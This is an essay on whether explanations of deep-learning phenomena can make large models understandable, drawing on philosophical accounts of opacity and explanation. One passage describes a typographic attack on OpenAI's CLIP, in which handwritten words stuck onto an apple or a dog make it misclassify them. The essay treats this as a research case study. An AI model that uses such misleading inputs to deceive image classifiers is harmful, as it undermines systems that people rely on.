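# Can explaining the phenomena of deep learning make large models understandable?

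## What is open to view and what is hidden in a large model

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs. People choose the general form of a calculation, and an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers in it. The resulting programs are neural networks. Those behind current chatbots contain billions of adjustable numbers or more, and networks of that size are called large models.

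Researchers can explain some of what neural networks do. They have worked out why, in certain small networks, accuracy on unseen examples can stay low for a long time and then jump. They have also traced how a language model picks the name that completes a sentence. Yet people in the field still call large models black boxes. Whether separate explanations like these could ever combine into an understanding of a whole model depends partly on what "black box" means, and writers use the term in quite different ways.

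### How a network computes

The basic unit is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 3 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1. The sum is 0.5 × 3 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 0.5, so the output is 0.5. If the second input rises to 2, the sum falls to −1.5 and the output is 0. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of these neurons would be equivalent to a single weighted sum plus a constant.

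Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer turns a list of numbers x into h = max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the biases. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters ("weights" for short), and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers, such as the 0.5 above, and they change with the input.

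A network with nine parameters can compute the "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Two hidden neurons compute h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. With both inputs at 0, h₁, h₂ and y are all 0. With one input at 1, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is 1. With both at 1, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 0. Reading the weights is enough to understand this network. One neuron counts the inputs that are on, the other responds only when both are on, and the output layer uses the second to cancel the first.

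Nobody needs to pick the nine numbers by hand. Training starts from random weights and a loss function L(θ), which measures how badly the network with weights θ does on the training examples. Gradient descent then repeats one update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight w that outputs wx, and one training example in which x = 2 should give 6. At w = 1 the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16 and the gradient is −16. With η = 0.05, one step moves the weight to 1.8 and the error drops to 5.76. In a large model, each step changes billions of weights at once, and the program estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples.

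Developers first train a language model on text that a program has split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Developers then train the model further on instructions and on human preferences. Nobody writes rules of grammar into the model at any stage. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) argues that such networks are hard to understand because developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data but not the values of the weights, and so do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem.

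Most current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced by Google researchers in 2017. A transformer keeps one list of activations for each token in the text, and every layer adds to these lists in two steps. In the first step, attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices to get a "query", a "key" and a "value". It scores an earlier token by multiplying the current token's query with the earlier token's key, entry by entry, and adding up the results. After a fixed rescaling, a function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get shares of 0.88 and 0.12. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the current token's list. In "Anna dropped the cup, and then she", a head might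 give most of its share at "she" to "Anna", which copies information about Anna to the later position. In the second step, a pair of ordinary neuron layers works on each position separately. The only other components are some rescaling and a record of word order.

A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents in its activations. In the nine-parameter network, "both inputs are on" is a feature, and h₂ represents it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan describes the usual picture of an image classifier, in which the first layer handles pixels, the next picks out lines and edges, and later layers respond to more abstract arrangements. In larger networks a feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many activations rather than a single neuron. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8), activations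 of (3, 4) contain the feature with strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, while activations of (4, −3) contain none of it.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components, such as neurons or attention heads, that researchers say carries out one task. In the exclusive-or network, the circuit is the entire network, so nobody could dispute it. In a large model, a proposed circuit includes only a small fraction of the components, and the claim that these carry out the task and the others don't is a hypothesis.

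### The puzzle of the open-weight model

Some developers publish the weights of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can download one of these open-weight models, run it, stop it at any layer and copy the activations. Researchers who train a network themselves can see even more. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, and that they know the equation for each update because they wrote it. Few sciences have this much access to what they study; neuroscientists, for example, don't have it even for a single mouse.

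Nobody can yet say how most of a large model's behaviour arises. In 2024, MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* quoted several theorists who said as much. The computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, one of those quoted, recalled that his group's account of why big networks generalise had seemed to cover the basics until models appeared that could speak a hundred languages. Much has happened since, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) still describes neural networks as open in their structure but closed to understanding.

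The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), wrote that someone who followed every molecule in a glass of water with a computer would have a mountain of tape but no idea how to find turbulence or temperature in it. A full log of a language model's activations presents the same problem. Physicists had the concept of temperature before anyone could follow a molecule, whereas it is often unclear which concepts to look for in a large model.

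### Senses of "black box"

In the plainest sense, a model is opaque when a company keeps its weights, code or training data secret. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel sets this sense aside, along with opacity that comes from a user's lack of training. She focuses on the opacity that remains for skilled people with full access.

Most of the philosophical literature starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Which elements are relevant depends on the agent. One mathematician may treat a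 step in a proof as part of the justification, while another may find it too trivial to mention.

Defining opacity as not knowing all the relevant elements of a system creates a difficulty because of the word "all". *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) connects this difficulty with what philosophers call the frame problem: nobody can tell in advance which pieces of knowledge will turn out to be relevant. If so, no agent ever knows all the relevant elements of anything complicated, and "opaque" applies to bicycles as well as neural networks. A graded notion avoids this. San Pedro defends one in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, and *Opacity thought through* proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. The graded notion also fits research practice better, since a new technique can make a network somewhat less opaque without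 making it transparent.

Humphreys and Zednik also interpret "impossible" differently in the stronger definition. Humphreys ties it to the nature of the agent. Zednik reads it as practical impossibility, which depends on time, money and computing power, and he infers that better analytic tools can reduce what is impossible to know. On that reading, a proof that a large model is essentially opaque would hold only for the tools available at the time. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to defining opacity by the limitations of agents and argues that some opacity in machine learning has other sources.

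Creel turns the matter round and asks what there is to know. She separates three kinds of transparency:

- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of which algorithm the program as a whole carries out, that is, the high-level rules by which it turns inputs into outputs. Climate models often lack it, because programmers have patched them for decades with local fixes that have no theoretical motive.
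- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm: what the parts are and how they interact to bring about the result. Cosmologists found out that they had lacked it when they compared two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that nobody had noticed.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the memory of a telescope under a balloon, and no study of the algorithm or the code will reveal it.

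Someone can have any of these kinds of transparency without the others. Creel grants that a person with the weights and an input could trace the response of every neuron in a smaller network and predict how it would classify a new image. That person would still not know why the network classifies correctly or how much each neuron contributed. They would know that the network learned by gradient descent, but not what algorithm it learned. So functional transparency is missing even where tracing is possible.

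Creel also gives a warning that applies directly to piecemeal explanation: a person can follow individual calculations in a program without understanding the whole. Some analysts call a program transparent if a person can step through the calculation from an input to an output. But a hopelessly tangled program may contain one path that is easy to follow, such as the one straight to an error message, and following it improves our knowledge only of that path. Even being able to follow every path would not be enough in practice without some model of how the parts fit together, because there are endlessly many possible inputs.

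For Zednik, whether a model is a black box depends on who wants to understand it and why. A system is opaque to an agent who doesn't know the facts about it that matter for that agent's purposes. His example is a system that estimates whether a loan applicant will repay. A bank teller needs to know what kind of entry the income field takes. A software engineer has to identify the internal variables that carry inputs to outputs, in order to repair or improve them, while a regulator wants to find out whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law. For many of these people, the weights are not the relevant facts. Even the engineer may find it more useful to know which features a network represents than to have a list of connection strengths, since features often do not map neatly onto individual parameters.

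The philosopher Florian Boge draws a different distinction, between two dimensions of opacity in deep learning. One concerns *how* a network learns, meaning the way training changes the function it computes. The other concerns *what* it has learned, meaning the regularities in the data on which its success depends. He illustrates the difference with particle physics. Physicists can give a network raw measurements, such as the momentum of individual particles, or quantities that experts have constructed from them, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. In one benchmark, a deep network did almost as well with the raw measurements alone as with both, so it had apparently learned the information that experts had put into the constructed quantities. The physicists could recognise this because they already knew that information. If a network made a new discovery,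 they might see that its predictions were correct without knowing what it had learned.

Boge treats the two dimensions as independent because researchers can study either one while holding the other fixed. They can track how information about inputs and outputs changes in the layers during training, regardless of what the data are about. They can also remove one physical quantity from the data and measure how much performance drops, without examining the network's internals.

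### Three test cases

A lookup table, an open-weight model and a closed model help to distinguish these senses. The table lists the answer that some language model would give to every possible input. It can exist only in a thought experiment, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, inputs of only ten tokens would need 50,000¹⁰ rows, or roughly 10⁴⁷. People outside the company behind the closed model can only send it text and read the reply.

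| | Lookup table | Open-weight model | Closed model, seen from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | None | None about the weights, often some about the training data | Weights, code and data |
| Functional transparency | Complete: find the row, read the answer | For the training procedure, hardly at all for the learned algorithm | Only the general type of system |
| Structural transparency | Complete | Every step is traceable, its contribution mostly unknown | None |
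| Run transparency | Complete | Nearly complete | Very little |
| What regularities the answers follow | Unknown | Mostly unknown | Mostly unknown |

The lookup table passes every one of Creel's tests, but its owner would still not understand why it gives the answers it does. The full and correct explanation of why it answers "Paris" to a question about France is that this row contains "Paris". Whether the table is opaque under Humphreys' definition depends on what one decides is relevant. If the rows count as relevant elements, the table is essentially opaque, because no human could know them all. If only the rule for using the table counts, it is transparent even to a child. The table is enough for someone who wants to know how the machine works, but not for someone who wants to know whether its answers about France are consistent with its answers about Germany.

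There is reason to expect more from a real model, because a network with a trillion weights is far too small to store 10⁴⁷ separate answers. It must exploit regularities, and an explanation can look for them. But a description of those regularities may not be short, and in the worst case it would be about as long as the list of weights.

The closed model comes closest to what people ordinarily call a black box. An outsider who saw only its answers could not tell it from the table. The company may also place instructions before the user's text or swap one version of the model for another, in which case even an accurate record of questions and replies omits part of the input. Sullivan agrees that there is little room for understanding in the extreme case where people know only inputs and outputs. Even then, what they already know matters. A box that returns 5,040 for the number 7 baffles only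 people who have never heard of factorials. Users of closed language models usually do have such background knowledge, since they know that the model is a transformer and roughly how companies train one.

If the company published everything, its model would move into the middle column of the table. Its own engineers have always been in that position. Secrecy is a serious obstacle for regulators and independent scientists, but removing it would not help solve the puzzle of the open-weight model.

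### Complexity instead of opacity?

Simon and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the openness of networks. They write that the obstacle to a scientific theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". The architecture, data, task and learning rule are all open to view, but they interact nonlinearly in a space with an enormous number of dimensions, and real data have resisted simple description. Simon and colleagues argue that such complexity can conceal simple regularities, as it did in physics.

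Part of the disagreement with the philosophers is about what "opacity" means. Simon and colleagues use it to mean a lack of access, and in that sense they are right that a network researchers train in the open is not opaque, although they also call deep learning "famously a black-box learning method" in their first sentence. Humphreys' sense removes the contrast between opacity and complexity, because the complexity of a computation is one of the things that make it opaque. Creel makes the same point about long programs, where a human could in principle check each step but would need more than a lifetime to check them all.

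The claim is also limited to a theory of the *learning process*, a programme called learning mechanics, which would mainly describe aggregate quantities. Its proponents say that such a theory should not describe everything, and compare it to a map, which is useful only because it leaves out most of the detail. One could have a complete theory of this kind and still not know how a particular model comes to refuse a particular request.

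Nguyen disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that the problem extends beyond complexity, since large collections of molecules are complex too. He argues that the features a network learns are not readily interpretable, unlike the components studied in other sciences, which have well-defined properties (an electron has mass and spin). He adds that other sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the atom or the cell, but it is often unclear whether a network's behaviour is due to individual neurons, interactions between layers, the course of training or the data.

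Nguyen seems right that the analogy with physics is incomplete. Statistics can describe a gas because its molecules are alike and the quantities of interest are averages over them. A language model's weights are not interchangeable, and much of what people want to know about the model (why it gave a particular answer, whether it would lie in a given situation) is not an average. But Nguyen describes what researchers lack at present, and suitable components and levels may still exist. If someone found them, the remaining problem would be complexity, and Simon and colleagues would have been right.

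### Understanding the model and understanding the world

Sullivan's argument is about how scientists can use a neural network to understand something in the world, rather than how they can understand the network itself. She starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, a board with two kinds of counters. A counter moves to the nearest free square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After some rounds the counters form clusters, even though each would stay put with only 30% of its own kind around it. People can learn from the simulation that mild preferences can produce segregation without knowing which programming language it was written in or where a particular counter went. But before they could use it to explain segregation in actual cities, they needed evidence that such preferences are at work there. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

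She then applies this to Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai in New York trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. In tests on 76,214 patients and 78 medical conditions, including schizophrenia, its predictions were more accurate than those of earlier methods. One of its makers said that they could build such models but did not know how they worked. Sullivan thinks the main reason doctors learn little about schizophrenia from the network is that nobody has shown that the markers it relies on have anything to do with the causes of the disease, rather than that its makers do not know how it works.

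One can accept all this and be no wiser about how Deep Patient works. Sullivan says so herself: black boxes in the implementation can prevent an understanding of the model, and her thesis is that they need not prevent an understanding of the phenomenon. Her argument therefore gives no reason to stop worrying about the opacity of large models when the model is the thing people want to understand. Someone who asks why a chatbot flatters its users has a question about the chatbot. (Boge thinks that opacity can obstruct the understanding of the world as well, namely where nobody can say what the network has picked up.)

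Link uncertainty does return when researchers use toy models to explain large ones. Toy models, which are common in deep learning research, are small networks trained on simple artificial tasks so that people can study them completely. Here the toy model corresponds to Schelling's board and the large model to the city. Even a flawless explanation of the toy model leaves open whether anything similar happens in the large one. MIT Technology Review reported in 2024 that theorists turn to small and older kinds of model because the large ones are too complex to study, and that it is not always clear whether their theories carry over.

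### The argument against piecemeal explanation

These considerations contribute to a pessimistic argument. No single author makes it in the form reconstructed below, though each step has its defenders.

1. Large models are opaque.
2. Explaining a phenomenon requires knowing how the network produces it.
3. Existing explanations cover single phenomena, mostly in small models or single circuits.
4. These explanations do not add up to an explanation of the whole, because the parts do not compose and the behaviour of the whole is emergent.

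So large models remain unexplained.

In this argument, a phenomenon is a repeatable and initially surprising regularity in how networks train or behave. Parts compose if someone can derive an explanation of the whole from explanations of the parts and how they connect. Emergence can be weak or strong. Humphreys describes simulations whose large-scale patterns cannot be derived from the rules by any route shorter than running the program, which philosophers call weak emergence. Strongly emergent behaviour would not follow from the parts and their interactions even in principle.

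The first premise is true if it refers to the learned algorithm and false if it refers to access, so anyone who relies on it has to say which. Some theories of explanation support the second premise because they require parts and causal relations between them, and Creel cites such theories when she argues that inputs and outputs alone are not enough for an explanation. Someone who thinks a law about training can explain without any mechanism will reject the second premise. The third premise describes the state of research, so new results can overturn it.

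Lasting pessimism depends on the fourth premise, which concerns what explanations of parts can ever deliver. Nguyen's remark that networks offer no clean levels of analysis is one ground for it, but that remark is only about the present. The other three premises alone show only that the work is unfinished, so "remain unexplained" means "have not been explained yet". If the fourth is also true, researchers could explain circuits and phenomena for decades and be no nearer to understanding the model.

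## What counts as an explanation of a neural network

A neural network's full equation is already an explanation of it, and anyone with the weights can work through that equation from an input to the output. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) calls this explanation trivial but in some sense perfect, since it predicts whatever the network does. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly describes a complete record of the calculation for an input x as a formal proof that the network gives the output it does for x.

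A list of the trillion multiplications that led a chatbot to refuse a request correctly answers why it refused, but doesn't help a person understand the refusal. Jeffares and van der Schaar think that writing out a network's computation like this lacks utility because it provides no general principle that anyone could use to build better networks. A short explanation can also lack utility, which they show with a deliberately absurd theory. They rounded the weights of some networks and counted the prime numbers among them. In examples of two puzzling training phenomena from the recent literature, the count closely follows performance on unseen data. But they fitted the theory after the fact, and encouraging prime-valued weights would not improve a network. They want explanations that hold beyond the case that prompted them.

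It is reasonable to require that an explanation be useful, but developers and regulators want different things from one, as Zednik argued about opacity. Calling the equation useless also doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Philosophers of science have proposed several general accounts of explanation since the 1940s, and these differ even on a small example.

### An apple with a word on it

In 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a network that its developers had trained on pictures together with text. One part of it turns a picture into a list of numbers v, and another part turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. To classify a picture, a user supplies some candidate labels. The program compares v with the list tₖ for each label, by multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and converts the results into probabilities:

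pₖ = exp(s v·tₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s v·tⱼ)

As an invented example, suppose that the constant s is 100, that v·t is 0.30 for "iPod" and 0.25 for "Granny Smith", and that there are no other labels. The exponents then differ by 5, and e⁵ is about 148, so a difference of only 0.05 in similarity gives "iPod" a probability of 99.3%.

When OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. The Decoder described two more of their pictures, in which the word "pizza" made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza and several dollar signs made it classify a poodle as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) includes a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" printed over it eight times. CLIP gave "iPod" 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

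The researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to a concept whether it appears in a photograph, as a symbol or in writing. Text in a picture can often control these neurons, and the dollar signs on the poodle activated one that responds to finance. OpenAI linked the weakness to this high degree of abstraction. When others later gave CLIP more detailed labels to choose from, such as an apple with a piece of paper saying "iPod" on it, it made the mistake much less often.

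CLIP is an old model, but the error is simple and people know a good deal about its cause, so it is a convenient case for trying out the accounts.

### What would explain the mistake?

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises. The deduction must depend on at least one law of nature, or something like a law. This is the *deductive-nomological* account. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) illustrates it with a steel ball that moves across a table. Magnetic fields attract ferrous metals, and someone has brought a magnet close, so the ball moves. Hempel later added a version for statistical laws, in which the premises make the event probable instead of certain.

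Two different answers about the apple fit this account. One is the full calculation, with the pixels, the weights and the rule that CLIP picks the label with the highest probability as premises. The other is a short argument: CLIP usually picks a label that matches a legible word in the picture, this picture contains the word "iPod", and "iPod" is on the list of labels. The second answer is only statistical, and its strength depends on how often CLIP picks the matching label.

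The full calculation may not contain a law. The answer follows from the weights and the pixels by arithmetic, which is not a law of nature. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* raises a related worry, that philosophers developed accounts of explanation like Hempel's mainly for concrete phenomena, while networks are mathematical models. One could reply that CLIP runs on physical machines, and that "this machine computes this function" is a regularity about them. If that regularity counts as a law, the calculation qualifies as an explanation, and Hempel's conditions give no reason to prefer the short argument to this trivial one.

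They also allow irrelevant premises. In a standard counterexample, someone casts a spell on a spoonful of salt. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt is hexed, so it dissolves. The deduction is valid, but the spell has nothing to do with why the salt dissolves. Similarly, one could deduce the mistake about the apple from a generalisation about pictures with "iPod" written in blue ink, even if the colour makes no difference.

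Wesley Salmon tried to exclude such cases by requiring causes. On his *causal-mechanical* account, an explanation shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. It cites causal processes, which can carry a mark from one place to another, and the interactions in which these processes change each other. For example, two sound waves with opposite phases can explain a silence. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver emphasize mechanisms. They hold that explaining a phenomenon requires identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, with no gaps between the starting conditions and the end state. A textbook diagram of protein synthesis is an example.

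For the apple, the starting condition is the picture and the end state is the label. A mechanist wants to know which components in between respond to the strokes of the letters, how these responses activate neurons for the concept, and how those neurons move the picture's list of numbers towards the list for "iPod". The finance neuron is one entity with a known activity, so it provides one part of the corresponding explanation for the poodle, but it doesn't explain how the network gets from strokes to a word.

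James Woodward's *interventionist* account requires less detail about what lies between cause and effect. An explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. In simplified form, X explains Y if an intervention that could affect Y only through X would change Y, and if the relation between them holds over some range of changes. Someone who changes the word on the paper and sees the label change with it has this kind of explanation. The dog that CLIP labeled a pizza suggests that the relation also holds for other words and objects. Removing the paper is a poorer experiment because it removes a white rectangle as well as a word, so an interventionist would also try a blank piece of paper. Using more detailed labels was also an intervention, and it showed that the mistake depended partly on the alternatives people had given CLIP.

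In Philip Kitcher's view, science explains through *unification*. Scientists derive descriptions of many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, which reduces the number of types of facts that people have to accept without further reason. Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, writes that a set of patterns unifies better the more phenomena it covers, the fewer kinds of premises it needs, and the more stringent its patterns are, meaning the more strictly they limit what may fill their blanks. Newton's mechanics is the model case, because the same laws, with different masses, positions and velocities, yield the motions of planets and projectiles and the rise of the tides.

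A pattern for CLIP might be that it picks the label for concept C when the picture contains a cue for C, the cue activates neurons for C, the label is available, and no other label has a stronger cue. If C is "iPod" and the cue is a written word, the pattern covers the apple and the meerkat. If the cue is dollar signs, it covers the poodle. It also covers some of CLIP's successes, because the same neurons may explain why the network recognises a concept in unusual renditions. A unificationist would value this link between the mistakes and the successes more than a precise account of any one picture. But the pattern is not very stringent as long as nobody can tell how strong a cue is without looking at CLIP's answer.

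The equation of CLIP does surprisingly well by most of these standards. It lets us deduce the output, includes every step at the level of weights, and lets us calculate the effect of any change to the pixels. But someone who wonders about the apple wants to know why CLIP's output was "iPod" *rather than* "Granny Smith", and the equation doesn't pick out the facts that matter to that question or express them in terms someone could use to ask it. It doesn't group the pixels of the word together or show that they made the difference. To find that out, a person has to suspect the word, change it and run the network again.

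### Does complexity put an end to explanation?

The *indefeasibility thesis* of Erasmus and colleagues states that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not make the phenomenon less explainable. Many people in machine learning believe that a network becomes less explainable as it becomes more accurate and complex. Erasmus and colleagues think this belief confuses explanation with understanding.

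They argue for this by taking each account of explanation in turn. Replacing the one law in a deduction with a hundred others that jointly imply it makes the argument harder to follow, but it is still a deduction from laws. An event also still has a causal or mechanistic explanation if someone discovers more causal processes behind it, or more entities and activities in the mechanism. They then turn to an 18-layer network that researchers trained on 41,479 mammograms to grade breast density. In a clinical trial, it agreed with expert assessments on 90% of images across four grades. They say one can explain each of its classifications by listing the weights, the architecture and the pixel values, and deducing the output from them.

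The argument is sound for deductive and mechanistic explanations, as Erasmus and colleagues define them. It is weaker for statistical explanations, where they contradict themselves. They say that information that makes an event improbable cannot explain it in Hempel's sense, but also that an explanation is merely less successful when new facts lower the event's probability. This matters mainly for claims about how accurate a network will be, since single outputs follow with certainty from the weights and pixels.

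The larger difficulty is that the thesis establishes very little. The list of weights is the trivial explanation again, and if that is enough, then every computer program anyone has ever run is explainable. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that readers may find this too much to accept. They answer that "explainable" was the wrong word for what people are worried about, and that the problem is to turn an available explanation into one that people can understand, which they call *interpretation*. Interpretation can be partial or total, can concern one output or the whole network, and can preserve the original explanation or only approximate it. On this view, what others call opening the black box is translating an explanation that already exists. This is a reasonable way to use the words, but it doesn't make the network any easier to understand.

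Prasetya agrees with them about the accounts they discuss but objects that they left out unification. On Kitcher's account, complexity counts against an explanation, because a good explanation covers much with little. Prasetya argues that the mammogram network fails this standard because it works for only one kind of image and because each of its enormous number of weights has to appear among the premises. Its patterns are stringent, since only pixel values can fill the blanks, but this can't make up for the other two problems. He concludes that AI systems in general are not explainable in the unificationist sense.

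This reply has two problems. First, Prasetya judges the network as a theory of breast tissue when he complains that it covers nothing else. The dispute was about whether anyone can explain the network, so the relevant range is what networks do. (Sullivan's distinction between understanding a model and understanding the world with its help applies here too.) The second problem is how he counts premises. Applying Newton's laws also requires the mass and position of every planet, but nobody concludes that mechanics is less unified in a solar system with more planets. Similarly, one could say that every layer follows the same pattern, h = max(0, Wx + b), and that the weights only supply values for it. Prasetya would presumably insist that the weights are brute facts that need explaining. He leaves room for such an explanation, because he says that the network fails unless a smaller set of principles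 yields the weights. The training procedure yields them, but only together with tens of thousands of mammograms, so whether such principles exist is still open.

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, grant that long lists of weights can make a body of explanations less unified, but argue that the individual derivations are still explanations. Kitcher's derivations are deductive arguments, for which Prasetya has accepted the thesis, and a derivation from a less unifying set still belongs to a set that unifies to some extent.

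This looks like a mistake. On the usual reading of Kitcher, a derivation explains only if it belongs to the set that *best* unifies our beliefs. He uses this requirement to rule out explaining why hexed salt dissolves by citing the spell. We can derive that the salt dissolves from "hexed salt dissolves", but the set that uses "salt dissolves" instead covers more facts with fewer patterns of argument, so the derivation about the spell doesn't count. If a derivation only had to belong to a set that unifies our beliefs somewhat, the one about the spell would count as an explanation.

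Their second point is stronger. Unification is a property of theories, so one can't assess it for a single output or network. One has to examine research on networks, which they think has already achieved some unification. Their evidence is rather thin. Developers do use gradient descent for many networks, and the architecture of the mammogram network can also sort ordinary photographs into over 1,000 categories, but a widely used method of making networks doesn't by itself let anyone derive what they do. A better example from their list is the approximation of a network by a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions, because people can apply it to many networks and get an explanation of the outputs each time.

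The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since both would ask in what sense AI systems are explainable instead of whether they are. Anyone who says that large models are too complex to explain therefore has to name an account of explanation on which complexity matters. Unification is the only such account in this dispute, and even on that account, whether large models can be explained depends on what researchers may still discover about the weights.

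### Mechanistic explanations and two kinds of faithfulness

Mechanistic interpretability explains a trained network's behaviour through its internal parts and their interactions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a more precise definition, which requires explanations to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The right-hand column of the table below applies each condition to the apple.

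| Condition | What it requires | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | An account of the network itself, rather than of the software around it | The app had no label for a fruit with a note on it |
| Ontic | Entities that really exist in the network | A separate reading module spelled out the word (if there is no such module) |
| Causal-mechanistic | A continuous chain of steps from input to output | Models like CLIP generally follow the text |
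| Falsifiable | Some possible observation that would count against it | CLIP chose the option that seemed best to it |

The third condition excludes several things that people ordinarily call explanations, including statements of purpose (such as that the heart exists to pump blood), bare correlations, and general laws. For example, "the metal rod expands because all metals expand when heated" is an explanation in Hempel's sense, but a mechanistic explanation has to mention that the atoms vibrate more and move further apart. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they are only drawing a boundary, and that research outside it can be just as valuable. A failure to explain large models mechanistically would therefore not show that nobody can explain them at all.

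The ontic condition is the hardest to check because features can't be seen directly, as weights can. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Whether the finance neuron misrepresented the poodle depends on which property it represents. If it represents piggy banks, it did. If it represents anything to do with money, it responded correctly to the dollar signs all over the picture, and the mistake arose only when the program had to choose from a list of labels. The pictures alone don't show which description is correct, though the two descriptions suggest different repairs.

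Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs. It is *explanatorily* faithful, over some set of data, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own. The nine-parameter network for "exclusive or" makes the difference easy to see. Call it program A:

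h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Program B computes the same function in another way:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Program A counts the inputs that are on, while program B has one neuron for "only the first" and another for "only the second". Suppose that A is the network and somebody offers B as the explanation of it. B gives the right output for all four combinations of on/off inputs, but it is wrong about what happens inside the network. A researcher can expose the error by turning both inputs on and setting h₂ to 0, which makes A give 2 while B still gives 0. Unfamiliar inputs also expose it. For 0.5 and 0.5, A gives 1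 and B gives 0. Anyone who wants to change a network, or to rely on it in new circumstances, therefore has good reason to care about its internal steps.

Explanatory faithfulness cannot be the only aim, though, because the trivial explanation reproduces every activation exactly and so is as faithful as possible by the definition above. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want explanations to be compact and to use the features the network has learned. In their view, a good explanation compresses, but compression is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand. Compactness can also conflict with faithfulness. A short explanation that skips from the written word to the neuron for the concept doesn't describe the layers in between, so the definition gives no clear way to score it there.

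They also need a reason to believe that an explanation which matches the activations is true. They borrow the argument, used by philosophers to defend science, that it would be a miracle if theories made accurate new predictions without being close to the truth. They argue that it would likewise be a miracle if an explanation correctly predicted what happens at each layer without roughly describing the network's own procedure. This argument has some force when the predictions are new, but none when a researcher has tried many descriptions and kept the one that fits, as the example of the prime-numbered weights shows.

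### When a false simplification explains

The simplest theory of gases treats molecules as points that never attract one another. Real molecules have a size and do attract one another, but the theory still explains why halving the volume of a gas at ordinary pressure roughly doubles its pressure, because size and attraction hardly affect that result. The theory can't explain why a gas turns into a liquid, because attraction between the molecules causes that change. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood like this an *idealisation*, and it does no harm as long as it concerns something that makes little difference to the question.

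In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), the philosopher Will Fleisher argues that simplified models of AI systems can provide understanding in the way that idealised models do in other sciences. Fleisher is answering critics who object that such models misdescribe the systems they are meant to explain.

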